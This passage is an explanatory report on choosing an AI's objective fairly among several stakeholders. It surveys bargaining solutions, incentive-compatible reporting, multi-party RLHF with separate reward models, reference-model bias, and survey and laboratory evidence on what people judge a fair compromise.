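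A developer can therefore limit the search to procedures that give nobody a reason to lie if the others are honest. *Incentive Compatibility and the Bargaining Problem* (Myerson, 1977) takes this approach and applies a generalised Nash solution to the expected utilities that such procedures can achieve. *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information* (Myerson, 1984) derives a solution from three axioms. The solution is efficient and equitable on "virtual" utility scales, which adjust each party's utility for the difficulty of keeping reports honest.

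Suppose the others in the consortium don't know whether stakeholder 3's outside option is worth 30 or 62. If it is 62, stakeholder 3 will refuse Y, which gives it only 60, so the consortium considers switching to W whenever stakeholder 3 claims to have 62. But stakeholder 3 would then claim 62 even if it had only 30, because W gives it 65.

A fee can't separate the two cases. It would have to cost at least 5 to deter the lie, but a stakeholder that really had 62 would pay no more than 3. A risk of cancelling the project can, because a stakeholder with a poor alternative has more to lose. If the project goes ahead with probability q after a claim of 62, lying doesn't pay when

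65q + 30(1 − q) ≤ 60

so q can be at most 6/7. The consortium would have to commit to abandoning a worthwhile project one time in seven when it hears that claim. It would probably do better to choose Y and give stakeholder 3 a payment worth 2, whatever it says about its outside option.

Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that some loss is unavoidable in a similar situation. Suppose a hospital may sell its records to a laboratory, each knows only its own valuation, and neither can be sure that a sale would benefit both. Without an outside subsidy, no procedure can complete every beneficial sale while making honesty and participation worthwhile for both. If each valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the best procedure completes a sale only when the laboratory's valuation exceeds the hospital's by at least 1/4, and it achieves about 84% of the possible gains.

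The theorem covers a sale with payments, so it doesn't apply directly to choosing an AI's objective. But it suggests that a consortium is much better off if everyone can be sure that some objective benefits all its members. For example, if no outside option could be worth more than 60, the consortium could choose Y without asking about outside options.

### Asking only for directions

*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking parties for less information. A mediator starts with a proposal, such as a chatbot's level of caution, and asks each party which direction it would most like the proposal to move. The mediator then moves the proposal slightly in a combined direction, giving more weight to parties whose favourite outcomes are further away, and repeats the process until the directions balance. A party that can't name a direction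 can instead answer questions about which of two proposals it prefers.

The mediator's method protects against parties exaggerating how strongly they prefer some settings to others. Suppose one party wants a setting of 0 and another wants 1. At a setting x, their losses are x² and (1 − x)², and each loses 1 if they can't agree. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both 0.5. If the first party reports a loss of x instead of x², its ranking of the settings stays the same, but the Nash solution moves to about 0.42 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to about 0.38. The mediator's result stays at 0.5 because the first party still wants to move towards 0.

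Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast in a simulation with ten agents choosing positions on a plane. When they distorted the utilities of half the agents without changing those agents' preferences, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions favoured those agents, but the mediated result stayed balanced. They also proved that no method using only directions can always find either of the two traditional solutions.

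A party can still lie about its favourite outcome. On a single scale, the mediator's weights produce the average of the parties' favourites, so a party can move the result toward what it wants by claiming a more extreme favourite. When there are several settings, the result also depends on how the developer measures them, because the mediator calculates distances between proposals.

The mediator's calculation doesn't use outside options, so no party gains by inventing one. But a party with a real alternative may reject the result and leave. The method also works only with settings that can change gradually, so the consortium couldn't use it to choose among its four objectives.

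### Lying to a vote and lying to a bargain

Neither voting rules nor bargaining rules provide a way to check whether a party has the preferences it reports. But a party can often gain more by lying in a bargain, because it can misreport how strong its preferences are as well as their order. The table shows the most each stakeholder could gain by misreporting its preferences while the other two are honest and every fallback is 0.

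| Rule | Honest winner | Stakeholder 1 | Stakeholder 2 | Stakeholder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | W | 40, by getting Y | Nothing | Nothing |
| Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky | Y | 40, by getting X | 10, by getting W | 35, by getting Z |

Under either bargaining rule, any one stakeholder can get its favourite by claiming that the other three objectives are almost worthless to it. It doesn't need to know the others' utilities, as long as they are honest and would accept its favourite. Under Borda, stakeholder 1 has to know roughly how the others will vote, and even the best false ballot gets it only its second choice.

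Bargaining also requires information about outside options and feasible outcomes, which gives parties more to lie about. The consortium can at least ask for evidence of these, but it can't check whether a ranking is honest. It could also ignore claims about outside options and assign every party the same fallback, but a member whose outside option really was as good as it claimed might then leave.

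The difference between the two families grows with the number of parties. In a Borda count with four options, one voter can change an option's score by at most 3 points, however many people vote. In a Nash product, one party in a thousand can reduce an option's score to zero by reporting that it gains nothing from it. Lotteries limit this power. If 999 parties value only option A and one claims to value only option B, the Nash lottery gives B a chance of one in a thousand. A developer who wants to bargain on behalf of many users therefore needs either a system that can mix outcomes or a minimum on the gain anyone may report.

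## Training a model on the chosen rule

So far the consortium's utilities have been numbers in a table. A developer who trains a language model has to estimate them from people's comparisons of its responses, and then build a bargaining or welfare formula into the training. That takes six steps:

1. Record which party made each comparison.
2. Fit a separate reward function for each party.
3. Fix each party's zero, for instance at what it gets from the existing model.
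4. If the rule uses ideals, estimate the most each party could get.
5. Train the shared model to maximise the chosen formula.
6. Report what each party gets from the trained model, as well as the combined score.

Ordinary RLHF skips most of this, because it fits one reward model to everybody's comparisons.

### What pooling can hide

*Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024, revised 2026) shows what can go wrong when a developer skips the first step. Party 1 values responses A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0, and party 2 values them at 0, 0.5 and 1. If the two parties supply equal numbers of comparisons, every response wins half of its comparisons. A pooled reward model then gives all three the same score, so the developer has no reason to choose B, the compromise, over A, which gives party 2 nothing. With separate rewards, the Nash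 product is 0.25 for B and 0 for A and C.

This example depends on an exact balance. In the paper's first version, the compromise was worth almost as much to each party as its favourite. If people never made mistakes, the pooled comparisons would still be tied. But if their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, a compromise worth 0.9 to both parties would win about 59% of its comparisons, and the pooled model would rank it first. Pooling doesn't always hide a good compromise, but a developer who has only pooled data can't tell when it has.

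### Learning many rewards from limited data

Separate reward functions need more data. Zhong and colleagues reduce the amount by assuming that the parties care about the same few things in different proportions. A pretrained model turns each prompt and response into a list of d numbers, φ. Party m's reward is then

R_m = θ_m·φ + C_0, where θ_m = U·α_m

All parties share the matrix U, which defines r combinations of the features, and α_m holds party m's weights on those combinations. C_0 is a constant.

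The simulation had 24 invented parties, 24 features and 3 underlying combinations of those features. Fitting each party separately means estimating 576 weights, while the shared version needs 144. The parties formed three clusters with different favourite responses, and half of the parties supplied twice as many comparisons as the rest. When the less active parties supplied 150 comparisons each, the average error in the rewards was 0.399 for the shared version and 0.622 for separate fitting. When they supplied 3,000 each, the errors were 0.119 and 0.225.

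The two pooled models the researchers tested did worse on Nash welfare however much data they had. One of them gave every party equal total weight, so unequal numbers of comparisons can't fully explain the worse results. The simulation doesn't test the assumption behind the shared version, though, because the researchers built the parties' rewards from exactly three combinations of features, and real stakeholders may have less in common.

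Some preferences contain cycles, which no reward function can represent. For these, Zhong and colleagues average the parties' pairwise margins with equal weights and compute a maximal lottery from the averages. They tested this with two parties, one of which supplied twice as many comparisons as the other. Pooling the comparisons led to that party's favourite, whereas equal weights favoured the other party's.

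### The constant that sets everyone's zero

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so they can't supply the zero point that the Nash product needs. The revised paper sets it with a constant, C_0, which is the same for every party and large enough to keep all their expected rewards positive. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that different values of C_0 may lead to different policies.

The choice of C_0 can change which policy is best, as their simulation shows. It has three possible situations, and C_0 is 8.5. With the rewards they list, the product is highest when the model gives each cluster its favourite response in one situation. If C_0 were 50, the best policy would give the first cluster its favourite in all three, because that has the largest sum. No comparison in the data could show which constant is right.

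C_0 sets the disagreement point, because multiplying the parties' values of θ_m·φ + C_0 is the same as multiplying their gains over a fallback of −C_0. But nobody has asked whether that fallback describes anything that would happen without an agreement.

A fixed constant also removes the Nash product's scale invariance, so a party can gain influence just by answering more consistently, as it can under a sum.

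The first version of the paper set each party's zero at its lowest reward from any response to the prompt, and suggested an existing model's reward as an alternative. If the zero is the lowest reward, a terrible response nobody wants can change the outcome, as it can with the anti-utopia point.

That version also multiplied the parties' gains on each prompt and then averaged the products. The revision averages each party's reward over all prompts before multiplying. Suppose that for each of two prompts the model can give two parties utilities of (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.4, 0.4). The original method picks the compromise both times, so each party averages 0.4. The revised method gives each party its favourite on one prompt, which raises both averages to 0.5, but a member of party 1 who only asks the prompt decided in party 2's favour gets nothing.

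### Optimising cautiously

Fitted rewards contain errors, and a model trained to maximise them may exploit those errors. Zhong and colleagues guard against this with pessimistic optimisation. For each policy, they work out the lowest value each party might plausibly get, given the data, and apply the formula to those values. They then choose the policy with the highest score.

They prove that with high probability the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times

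C* × √((r² + d·r²·log(d)/M + log(M/δ)) / n)

where M is the number of parties, n is the number of comparisons from each, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C* is larger when the comparisons say little about the best policy. Extra parties help the developer to learn U, but each party still has to supply enough comparisons to reveal its own weights. The same bound holds for the sum, the Nash product and the minimum, so a developer can choose among them on ethical grounds without worrying that one needs far more data.

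The guarantee requires that the developer know who the parties are, that their preferences stay the same, that their rewards be linear in known features, and that their labels be honest. A single strategic labeller can do great damage under a rule that maximises the sum. The theorem compares only policies that never randomise. The researchers could check all 729 of these in the simulation, which would be impossible for a language model. They list scaling the method to language models as future work.

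### Equal fractions of what each group could gain

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also needs each party's ideal. Han and colleagues apply it to a single predictive model that serves several groups. R_g(f) is predictor f's average error for group g, f_0 is a baseline predictor, and f*_g is the best predictor for that group alone. The group's relative improvement is

ρ_g(f) = (R_g(f_0) − R_g(f)) / (R_g(f_0) − R_g(f*_g))

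Their method, Maximin Relative Improvement, picks the predictor whose smallest ρ_g is largest. The baseline is the disagreement point. If the baseline is one of the available predictors, no group can end up with a larger error than under the baseline, because choosing the baseline would give every group a score of 0.

Han and colleagues used data from the 2018 American Community Survey to predict the incomes of full-time workers. They divided the workers in each of the 50 states by sex or by race and predicted income from age, education, marital status or householder status, which made 400 cases. For each case, they trained models with 10,001 weightings of the two groups to map the available trade-offs. One group's possible improvement ranged from 0.04 to 3.48 times the other's, and in 26% of cases the two differed by more than a factor of two.

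In the North Dakota case, the method gave both groups 57% of the improvement over the baseline that they could have had. Minimising the largest shortfall instead left white workers at −74%, which is worse than the baseline.

These experiments used linear models with one or a few features. The theory assumes a convex problem, in which blending two predictors never produces a larger error than the average of their errors. Large neural networks generally don't meet this condition, and Han and colleagues leave such models to future work. They also don't offer an efficient way to compute the solution when there are many groups.

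### Different answers for different groups

A chatbot with information about its users can treat them differently. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a policy whose responses depend on which groups a user belongs to. The groups may overlap. Each group's benchmark is the single mix of responses that would be best for that group on average. The group's distortion is its welfare under the benchmark divided by its welfare under the trained policy. A distortion of 1.25, for example, means the group gets 80% of its benchmark welfare.

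Each user supplies only one comparison. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, then as data accumulate the upper bound on every group's distortion approaches

(β/2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

where β measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. The limit is about 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.5 when β is 5. It gets worse as people choose more reliably because their choices then reveal less about how much they care. Groups whose members share a favourite response can do much better, with distortion close to 1.

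In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning from human feedback, which gives everyone the same mix. The researchers simulated the comparisons from these ratings. Small groups get weaker guarantees. With plenty of data, the main error term for a group containing 1% of users is ten times as large as for the whole population.

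The method can't settle conflicts over a result that everyone shares, such as the order of a triage queue.

### When the reference model is the fallback

RLHF usually penalises a model for drifting from a reference model, which Cai and colleagues say is typically the model after its initial fine-tuning. A developer could also use each party's expected reward from the reference model as that party's disagreement utility, since this is what each would get if training stopped there.

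The reference model can favor the stakeholder who built it, and the Nash solution can preserve nearly all of that advantage. Suppose stakeholder 1 built the reference model, and it acts on X 70% of the time and on W, Y and Z 10% each. The three stakeholders' fallbacks are then 79.5, 50.3 and 50. If the trained model can also mix objectives, the Nash solution gives them about 80, 51 and 51. With fallbacks of 0, it would give them about 66, 58 and 57.

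The penalty has a similar effect even if the developer never names a fallback. Suppose the developer maximises the sum of rewards, S, minus γ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of drift. In the best policy, the odds of response a over response b are

(reference model's odds) × e^((S(a) − S(b))/γ)

If two responses, a and b, have the same sum across the parties and the reference model gives a nine times as often as b, the trained model will too. This favors the party that prefers a.

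The guarantees from Brodkey and colleagues also depend on the reference model, because they limit how far the trained policy and each group's benchmark may drift from it. If the limit is zero, only the reference model qualifies, so every group has a distortion of 1 however badly that model serves it. A looser limit can still favour one side. Suppose the reference model gives the majority's favourite answer half the time and the minority's 1% of the time. A limit just loose enough for the majority to get its favourite every time would let the minority get its favourite only about 28% of the time. If the minority valued nothing else, a policy that reached 28% would still give it a distortion of 1.

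Before training, a developer can check for this bias by calculating what each party already gets from the reference model as a fraction of that party's ideal. The developer can also retrain with a weaker penalty or a different reference model. If one party's result drops sharply, that party was probably benefiting from the original reference model.

### Procedures tested on simulated parties

Two other projects focus on how the parties reach an agreement. *Bargaining Over Bias*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, considers stakeholders who must agree on three settings: the maximum disparity between groups, the weight given to harm, and the maximum loss of accuracy. Its Median-then-Nash protocol uses medians to narrow the range of settings and then applies Nash bargaining.

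In a simulation with 20 stakeholders and 150 rounds, the protocol produced total satisfaction of 4.06, about 1.6 times the 2.54 from Nash bargaining alone. It reached agreement in every round, while a rule requiring unanimity never did. But Nash bargaining isn't designed to maximise total satisfaction, so the higher total doesn't show that the protocol is fairer. The total also leaves out what happens to the people the AI system later judges.

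*Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina et al., 2026) trains a language model by making it bargain with a copy of itself. The two copies of Qwen3-14B take opposing roles, such as cutting costs and maximising quality, and discuss a dilemma for up to seven turns. One of the 1,100 dilemmas concerns a hospital with two critical patients and one ventilator. A second language model decides whether the copies have agreed and scores their solution from 0 to 5, giving 0 if they have not agreed. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the statements that led to high scores.

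Anantaprayoon and colleagues report that the model became much better at resolving conflicts without losing general ability. But the score measures "Collective Agency", which the researchers define as continual growth in knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality rather than a fixed target. It doesn't measure how well either role achieved its goals, so a lopsided deal could score highly. The score of 0 for failure also acts as a disagreement point. It teaches the model that any agreement with a positive score is better than none, even though a party with a good outside option would do better to refuse some of those agreements.

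Simulated parties are useful for testing whether an algorithm works, because researchers know their true preferences and can measure exactly how far a result falls short. Simulations can also show whether a procedure reaches a decision and how much data it needs. They can't show whether real stakeholders have the assumed kind of preferences, would report them honestly or would accept the result, because researchers program how simulated parties behave, including whether a hospital leaves the consortium.

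### Warning signs in training

A combined score can hide a large loss for one stakeholder. Utilities of 60, 60 and 60 have the same product as 100, 54 and 40, so a developer who watches only the product could miss stakeholder 3's drop from 60 to 40.

The product is also unstable when one party's gain is close to zero. If stakeholder 3's fallback were 59, its gain from Y would be 1, and Y's product would be 3,600. A one-point error in estimating stakeholder 3's utility would either double that product or reduce it to zero. In training that maximises the sum of the logarithms of the gains, each party's influence is inversely proportional to its gain, so stakeholder 3 would have 60 times as much influence as stakeholder 1. The usual signs of this problem are that one party's weight is far larger than the others' and that results vary between training runs. Lowering the zero point from which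 each party's gain is measured makes training steadier, but it also moves the result towards the outcome with the largest sum of gains. The program should also reject any outcome that leaves a party below its fallback before it multiplies the gains, since gains of −10, −10 and 5 have a product of 500.

Kalai–Smorodinsky has a different weak point, the estimate of each party's ideal. A developer might estimate the ideal by training a model for that party alone, but such training tends to find responses that the reward model overrates, so the estimate will often be too high. If stakeholder 1's ideal were estimated at 145 instead of 100, the consortium would switch from Y to X. The estimate is suspect if it varies between runs, or if the party dislikes the responses that supposedly suit it best.

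Measurement errors matter most for a party with little to gain. In North Dakota, white workers had about a tenth as much possible improvement as non-white workers, so the same error in measuring a predictor's performance would change their fraction of that improvement about ten times as much. Because error usually shrinks with the square root of the sample size, estimating their fraction as precisely would take about a hundred times as much data.

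Pessimistic optimisation can hurt a party that has provided too little data. Suppose stakeholder 3 has compared few responses like Y, so its utility from Y could be anywhere from 40 to 80, while the other estimates are exact. Y's cautious product is 60 × 60 × 40, or 144,000, which is less than X's 180,000. The consortium therefore picks X, and stakeholder 3 gets 40 instead of the 60 it would have got from Y. If the range of plausible rewards is much wider for one party than for the others, the developer should ask that party for more comparisons, especially of responses that might make good compromises.

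## What people judge to be a fair compromise

A developer can follow every training step correctly and still produce compromises that most people would reject. The developer can check the chosen rule against surveys in which people judge compromises between others, and against experiments in which people bargain over real money.

### The sum against the Nash product

Moore and colleagues asked Americans to choose between proposals favoured by the utilitarian sum and those favoured by the Nash product. Participants imagined that their local health department wanted advice on three proposals that would affect three groups of 33 people, and they picked the "best compromise". Depending on the version, the proposals made medical visits cheaper, shortened the wait or the journey, or lengthened people's lives.

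In one scenario, the proposals cut the average cost of a visit by these amounts, in dollars:

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum picks proposal two, which saves the most money overall. The product picks proposal three, because proposal two gives group 1 almost nothing.

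Since the formulas usually agree, Moore and colleagues chose 18 scenarios where they disagree from each of two sets. In the first set every outcome was 1, 51 or 101, and in the second it could be anything from 1 to 101. Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a bar chart whose area matched the sum, a three-dimensional box whose volume matched the product, or both. For the first set, each of these four conditions had 102 participants, who each answered four questions.

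| Visual aid | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal | Chose the third proposal | Chose the shared favourite when the formulas agreed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 54% | 17% | 29% | 42% |
| Area chart | 76% | 12% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% | 15% | 64% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% | 16% | 76% |

Participants favoured the product over the sum by at least three to one in every condition, and the pattern was the same for the wider range of outcomes. Support for the product was highest among people who saw the area chart, even though that chart displayed the sum. Participants who saw only numbers seem to have found the task hard. When both formulas favoured the same proposal, these participants chose it only 42% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

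The participants were not typical Americans either. Moore and colleagues recruited experienced Mechanical Turk workers and admitted only those who passed a chart-reading test, which about 80% failed.

### Other reasons for the same answers

People may prefer proposal three without caring about products. When outcomes can only be 1, 51 or 101, the two formulas can rank a pair of proposals in opposite orders only if one gives two groups 101 and the third group 1, while the other gives everyone 51. Someone who likes equal shares or wants to protect the worst-off group would choose the proposal that gives everyone 51, which also has the higher product.

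Moore and colleagues tested some of these alternatives. Participants strongly preferred the compromise with the highest product to the one with the highest minimum when the two differed. They also preferred it to the compromise with the highest sum after a penalty for inequality, whenever those two differed. But at some moderate penalties, the product and the penalized sum always favored the same compromise in the scenarios tested, so the results don't show which rule better matches people's judgments. The researchers also doubt that people do the multiplication in their heads.

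Moore and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which people preferred the largest total benefit to the best outcome for the worst-off. People may dislike both leaving one group with nothing and giving up a lot of total benefit for a small gain for the worst-off. Maximizing the product of the groups' benefits is one of several formulas that avoid both.

In the consortium, these judgments favour Y over X. However, Y is unusually attractive to people who value equality because it gives every stakeholder exactly 60, and a real list of objectives may not include an option this equal.

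The survey also gave every group the same fallback. Suppose instead that groups 2 and 3 could each save $50 a visit without the department's help. Relative to these new fallbacks, proposal three has gains of 51, 1 and 1, for a product of 51, while proposal two has gains of 1, 51 and 51, for a product of 2,601. The Nash bargaining solution would therefore switch to proposal two, which most participants rejected when fallbacks were equal. The survey supports the Nash welfare function, but it provides no evidence about whether better outside options should give a group more influence.

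### How often the choice of formula matters

Moore and colleagues applied both formulas to three existing datasets about moral choices. The formulas conflicted in about 15% of cases from Value Kaleidoscope, a system that lists the values for and against an action, but in about 1% of cases from each of the other two. They treat these figures as rough because the figures depend on how one turns moral opinions into numbers.

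In one conflict, Owen wants to send flowers to his friend Jake's girlfriend in Jake's name to patch up their relationship. The system listed values such as friendship and compassion, along with honesty and the girlfriend's right not to be deceived. With each value weighted by its relevance, the result was against sending the flowers under the sum and in favor under the product.

The formula may matter less when a system looks for statements that nearly everyone can accept. Moore and colleagues describe work by Bakker and colleagues, who trained a model to predict how much each person would agree with a proposed consensus statement. They combined the predictions using the sum, the product and the minimum. All three performed similarly, and all did better than ignoring individual preferences.

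### Language models as judges of compromise

Moore and colleagues gave the same scenarios to five language models, with written calculations in place of the charts. When the formulas favored different proposals, GPT-4 chose the one with the highest product in 83% to 93% of cases and never chose the one with the highest sum. Claude 3 Opus gave similar results.

GPT-4 did worse on scenarios where the formulas agreed. It chose their shared favourite 65% of the time when the prompt described only the product, and 40% to 45% of the time when the prompt described only the sum, both formulas or neither. People with charts chose it 64% to 76% of the time. But without any aid, GPT-4 chose it 40% of the time and people 42%, so at least part of the gap may come from how much the aids helped people.

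GPT-4 usually found the proposal with the largest area or volume when the researchers asked for it directly, but it didn't reliably use either calculation to find a good compromise. A model might instead be doing what Claude 2.1 did in one answer. It calculated that two proposals had the same total and chose the one that divided the benefit more evenly.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to the models of 2026. The pattern still suggests that it is useful to test whether a model meant to stand in for stakeholders finds the compromises that both formulas recommend, since agreeing with people on hard cases isn't enough.

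### How strongly fallbacks affect real bargains

Laboratory experiments on bargaining provide more evidence about unequal fallbacks. In a typical experiment, two people divide a sum of money and each gets a known payment if they fail to agree. If both value money in proportion to the amount, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give party 1

½ × (total + party 1's fallback − party 2's fallback)

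If two parties are dividing £10, and their fallbacks (what each gets if they fail to agree) are £4 for party 1 and £2 for party 2, party 1 should get £6. Its share should rise by 50p for each extra pound in its own fallback and fall by 50p for each extra pound in party 2's.

People respond to changes in their fallbacks much less than predicted. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) varied the fallbacks at random. The response was about 40% of the predicted size when each person made a single demand without seeing the other's, and about 60% when people could exchange offers freely. At the 60% rate, party 1 would get about £5.60 instead of £6. Risk aversion couldn't explain the weak response, but a simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs could.

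*How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017) reports a later experiment in which 176 people in Aberdeen had to earn their fallbacks. They spent five minutes turning strings of letters into numbers, at 15p per string, and one member of each pair had shorter strings. Each pair then bargained over £10. In about a quarter of pairs, one person had earned more than £5 and would lose money by agreeing to an equal split.

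| Larger fallback | Procedure | Equal splits, as a share of agreements | Response, as a share of the prediction |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Below £5 | One demand each | 54% | 25% |
| Below £5 | Free exchange of offers | 42% | 68% |
| Above £5 | One demand each | 5% | 72% |
| Above £5 | Free exchange of offers | 8% | 87% |

Equal splits nearly disappeared when they would have cost someone money. When pairs could exchange offers freely and the fallback was above £5, the response was close enough to the prediction that the difference could have been due to chance. But one in five pairs exchanging offers freely failed to agree, even though a deal could always have left both people better off.

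Whether people earned their fallback seems to matter less than one might expect. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 1985 experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer in which people took advantage of a strong position only if they had won it in a game and the instructions made clear that doing so was acceptable. The instructions had a larger effect than winning the game. Even then, the person in the stronger position got less on average than their fallback, perhaps because the bargaining was face to face. Feltovich later found that people respond slightly more to a fallback they have earned than to one assigned at random.

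### Equal shares with a minimum

The tendency towards equal splits resembles the outside-option principle, which experimenters call "deal-me-out". Under this rule, the parties split equally unless one has an outside option worth more than half the total. Binmore and colleagues tested the rule in experiments on bargaining with alternating offers. Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello (2023) write in *Bargaining Under Liquidity Constraints* that the evidence from those experiments seems to favour deal-me-out over a rule that gives each party the value of its outside option and splits the remainder equally.

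Deal-me-out predicts that a fallback of £4 out of £10 will have no effect, but people who exchanged offers in Aberdeen showed about two thirds of the response that the Nash solution predicts. For fallbacks above £5, the Aberdeen measure can't distinguish the two rules, because it adds the effects of both parties' fallbacks, and this total is the same whether a party gets exactly its fallback or its fallback plus a share of the remaining gains.

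*On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) compared six bargaining rules. In Paris and Tokyo, 210 people played the owners of virtual chicken farms. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 hens, could freely send chat messages and offers, and earned money from the eggs. The experiment's 12 versions varied in how many eggs each farm's hens laid, how heavily the farm was taxed and how many hens it got without a deal.

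Equal earnings were the most common agreement. On average, deal-me-out came closest to the agreements, while the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions predicted them poorly. In five versions, equal earnings left one person with less than their fallback, but a significant fraction of pairs still chose them. Pairs rarely did so when that person had to give up 62% or more of their fallback.

The results also conflict with scale invariance. Suppose two farmers are dividing 150 hens, which would each lay two eggs for the first farmer but only one for the second, and neither farmer gets anything if they fail to agree. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give each farmer 75 hens, so the first earns twice as much. To earn the same, the first farmer must get 50 hens and the second 100. Each then gets 100 eggs, but the total falls from 225 to 200. Participants could see each other's earnings and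 tended to want them equal.

Duffy and colleagues had buyers and sellers agree on both a quantity and a price. In some versions, the buyer had too little money to pay for the most profitable quantity. The agreements fitted the Nash solution less well than Kalai's 1977 rule, which gives both sides equal gains when they have equal bargaining power. Steinerberger cites the experiment as evidence for something close to Kalai–Smorodinsky, but Duffy and colleagues didn't test that solution, because it responds to the buyer's shortage of money in much the same way as Nash does. The experiment also doesn't show how outside options affect agreements, since both sides got 0 without a deal.

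People don't always choose equality here either. Duffy and colleagues describe an experiment by Galeotti and colleagues in which pairs chose from two or three fixed allocations, much as the consortium must. A substantial proportion of pairs chose an unequal allocation with a larger total, even when an equal and efficient one was available.

All of these experiments required both people to agree. *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017) shows that under unanimity a party's expected payoff rises with its fallback. Under majority rule, a higher fallback can reduce the payoff, because the others can form a coalition with parties who will accept less. In the consortium, stakeholders 1 and 2 might leave out stakeholder 3 if they could build the AI without it.

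### What such judgments can prove

The experiments are most useful for predicting which rules people will tolerate. When stakeholder 3 can get 50 alone, the Nash product selects Z if that 50 counts as its fallback and Y if it counts only as a minimum. Judging by the experiments, stakeholder 1 would probably resent Z, while stakeholder 3 might accept Y without much protest, because Y gives it an equal share and more than it could get alone. This prediction extrapolates from pairs of students dividing small sums to organisations choosing what an AI will do, and managers who answer to shareholders may press an advantage harder than students do.

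The experiments also apply the formulas to money, whereas the theory applies them to utility. If people dislike earning more than their partner, their utilities already include some concern for fairness, and the Nash solution might fit those utilities better than it fits the payments. A developer who collects stakeholders' utilities and then adds an adjustment for equality could count that concern twice.

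The idea that popular judgments are evidence of what is fair is more controversial. Philosophers have long argued from their own intuitions about invented cases, and Rawls and Harsanyi reached opposite conclusions about protecting the worst-off. A survey at least shows whether an intuition is widely shared. But people can share a prejudice, and someone may accept a bad deal only because they expect nothing better. If bargaining power shouldn't affect justice, as Rawls held, the fact that people yield to it in a laboratory doesn't make the result fair. Similarly, people's weak response to fallbacks doesn't refute Gauthier, who was describing what rational people would agree to.

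Using a survey to choose the formula is also a form of majority rule. The sum received between 11% and 18% of answers, and the people who chose it may have had good reasons that a multiple-choice question couldn't record. The participants had no stake in the health proposals and didn't discuss them with anyone who did. Being asked for a "compromise" may have steered some of them towards the middle option.

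A consortium could run a more relevant test on its own members or on the people its AI will affect. It could describe Y and Z without naming any formula, tell one group that stakeholder 3 has no alternative and another that it could get 50 alone, and ask both groups which objective is fair and which they would accept. It could also vary whether stakeholder 3 built its alternative, got it by luck or took it from the others. Hoffman and Spitzer's results suggest that the wording needs care, because telling people they are allowed to use an advantage can change how much they use it.
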